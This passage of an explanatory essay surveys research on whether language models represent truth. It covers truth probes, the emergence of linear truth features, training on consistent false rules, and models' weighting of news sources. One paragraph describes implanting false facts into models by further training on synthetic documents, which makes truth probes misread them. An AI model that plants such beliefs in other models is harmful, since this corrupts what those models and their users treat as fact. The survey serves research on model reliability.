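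Another test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were correct, the answers matched political leaning better than correctness for every unsupervised method except those that combined many probes based on principal component analysis (PCA), a technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. The same was true of a probe trained on the right answers to easy questions about which number is larger, so training on these simple facts was not enough to make the probe track correctness in political claims.

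Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with claims about what governments ought to do. They thought a good method should give the political claims middling scores, but the methods gave them scores about as extreme as those for arithmetic. An interpreter who used those scores would accuse people of factual errors in disputes about values.

### Why would training produce a truth feature at all?

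Probes trained on correct labels find directions in the activations that separate many true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the fact that falsehoods tend to occur together. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of the events mentioned had certainly not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. A model that detects one false claim can therefore improve its predictions by assigning a higher probability to another.

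They tested the idea with very small networks and artificial texts of four words, such as "France Paris Churchill British". With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the network can infer from the first fact whether the text is correct or random, it saves up to H(ρ) bits in predicting the second, where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. This maximum is one bit when half the texts are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the networks developed a linear truth feature after they had memorised the facts.

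In the simplest network, the feature comes from comparing the network's stored answer for France with the word it has just read. The network retrieves the answer and combines it with the word. If they match, parts of the two signals cancel, leaving a shorter vector. A later step rescales every such vector to the same length, which makes the next prediction more confident after a match than after a mismatch.

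This lets a network treat a particular claim as wrong, but "true" here means whatever usually follows the subject in the training text. Suppose nine out of ten texts say that lump 8 is gold and one chemist says that it is pyrite. The network stores the majority's answer, so the chemist's correct statement looks like a sign that the rest of her text will be false. The witness model handled this case no better.

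In larger models, *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts, either with prompts or by further training on synthetic documents. Standard truth probes then classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. Such probes can show what a model treats as true, but not whether the text it was given was reliable. Role-playing has a weaker effect. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), giving a model the persona of someone with a historically different worldview shifts its internal truth representations only partway.

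### Does training favour truth over a consistent falsehood?

If right and wrong answers are equally common in the training data, we can test whether training favors the truth for some reason other than frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

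Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong answer can make a model seem to favor correct answers when it only copies frequencies. If the error can take ten forms, for example, such a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced. By this measure, a model that only copies frequencies gives the correct answer a share of exactly 50%.

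| Errors in training | Correct share, 86 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The larger networks learned from a different set of problems but showed the same pattern. Training gave the correct answer a modest advantage over scattered errors but none over a consistent false rule. (The 48.8% is below half mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter.) When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the network preferred the false system in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, it preferred the false system in 90%.

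The local lore about gold is a consistent error of this kind. Krestnikov's training data contained nothing like an assay, so the networks had no independent check on the false rule. The result applies only to text and leaves open what a model like the Scientist AI would learn if its data included measurements.

Krestnikov had expected networks to reject a false rule more strongly the longer its description was, but withdrew the claim when a direct test didn't support it. False rules that stored 64 constants did no worse against the truth than rules that stored one. One simple false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem, was an unexplained exception to the main result. It did worse against the truth, leaving the correct answer with 55.6%. Ordinary training doesn't reliably remove consistent errors, but we can't yet say which ones survive.

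A later study, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether full-sized models separate what is true from what sounds true. It gave models a prompt with obvious examples, such as the true claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the false one that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then asked them about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The examples in the prompt fit "true" and "sounds true" equally well, as a pupil's small sums fit both addition and quaddition, so they did not settle which one the model should use.

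At some points in training, the models tracked what is true, but a little later they went back to tracking what sounds true, even though their results on ordinary benchmarks were stable. A model may therefore correct a popular misconception at one stage of training and repeat it at the next. Researchers who test for a truth feature only once, on one version of a model, could easily get a misleading answer.

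### Do models give more weight to reliable sources?

People often decide whether to believe a surprising claim by considering who made it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it what figure a named news source gave, and asked again. The source's figure was the correct answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, using 132 real news sources of varying popularity and reliability. The models included GPT-5 but none released since.

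The models changed their answers by almost the same amount whoever the source was. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at distinguishing sources. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer against a false claim 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the models, wrong first answers moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of all trials against 21.3%). The models could reject a mistaken source when their first answer was right, but they were poor at using sources to correct a wrong one.

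Part of the problem is that the models only partly used their own assessments of the sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each source first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established measure of reliability. Even with this instruction, the models' changes of answer correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings.

The experiment assigned the figures to sources at random, so the reliable sources were no more accurate in these trials than the others. A model that ignored the source would have been just as accurate. The low correlations show that the models didn't use reputation as a reasonable person would, but they don't show that this caused the models' errors here.

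Direct instructions don't always help either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a topic from two sources and ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was unknown, the unreliable source still influenced 43.1% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24.0% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A source's general reputation is a crude guide, because the source may be reliable on one subject and not on another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) therefore uses fictional informants with known accuracy records, who give either a natural or a spiritual explanation of the same event. Because the informants are fictional, the model can't rely on what it has learned about real sources. The experiment can show how much a good record on one subject increases a model's trust on another, but not whether that trust is deserved, because the task has no designated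 correct explanation.
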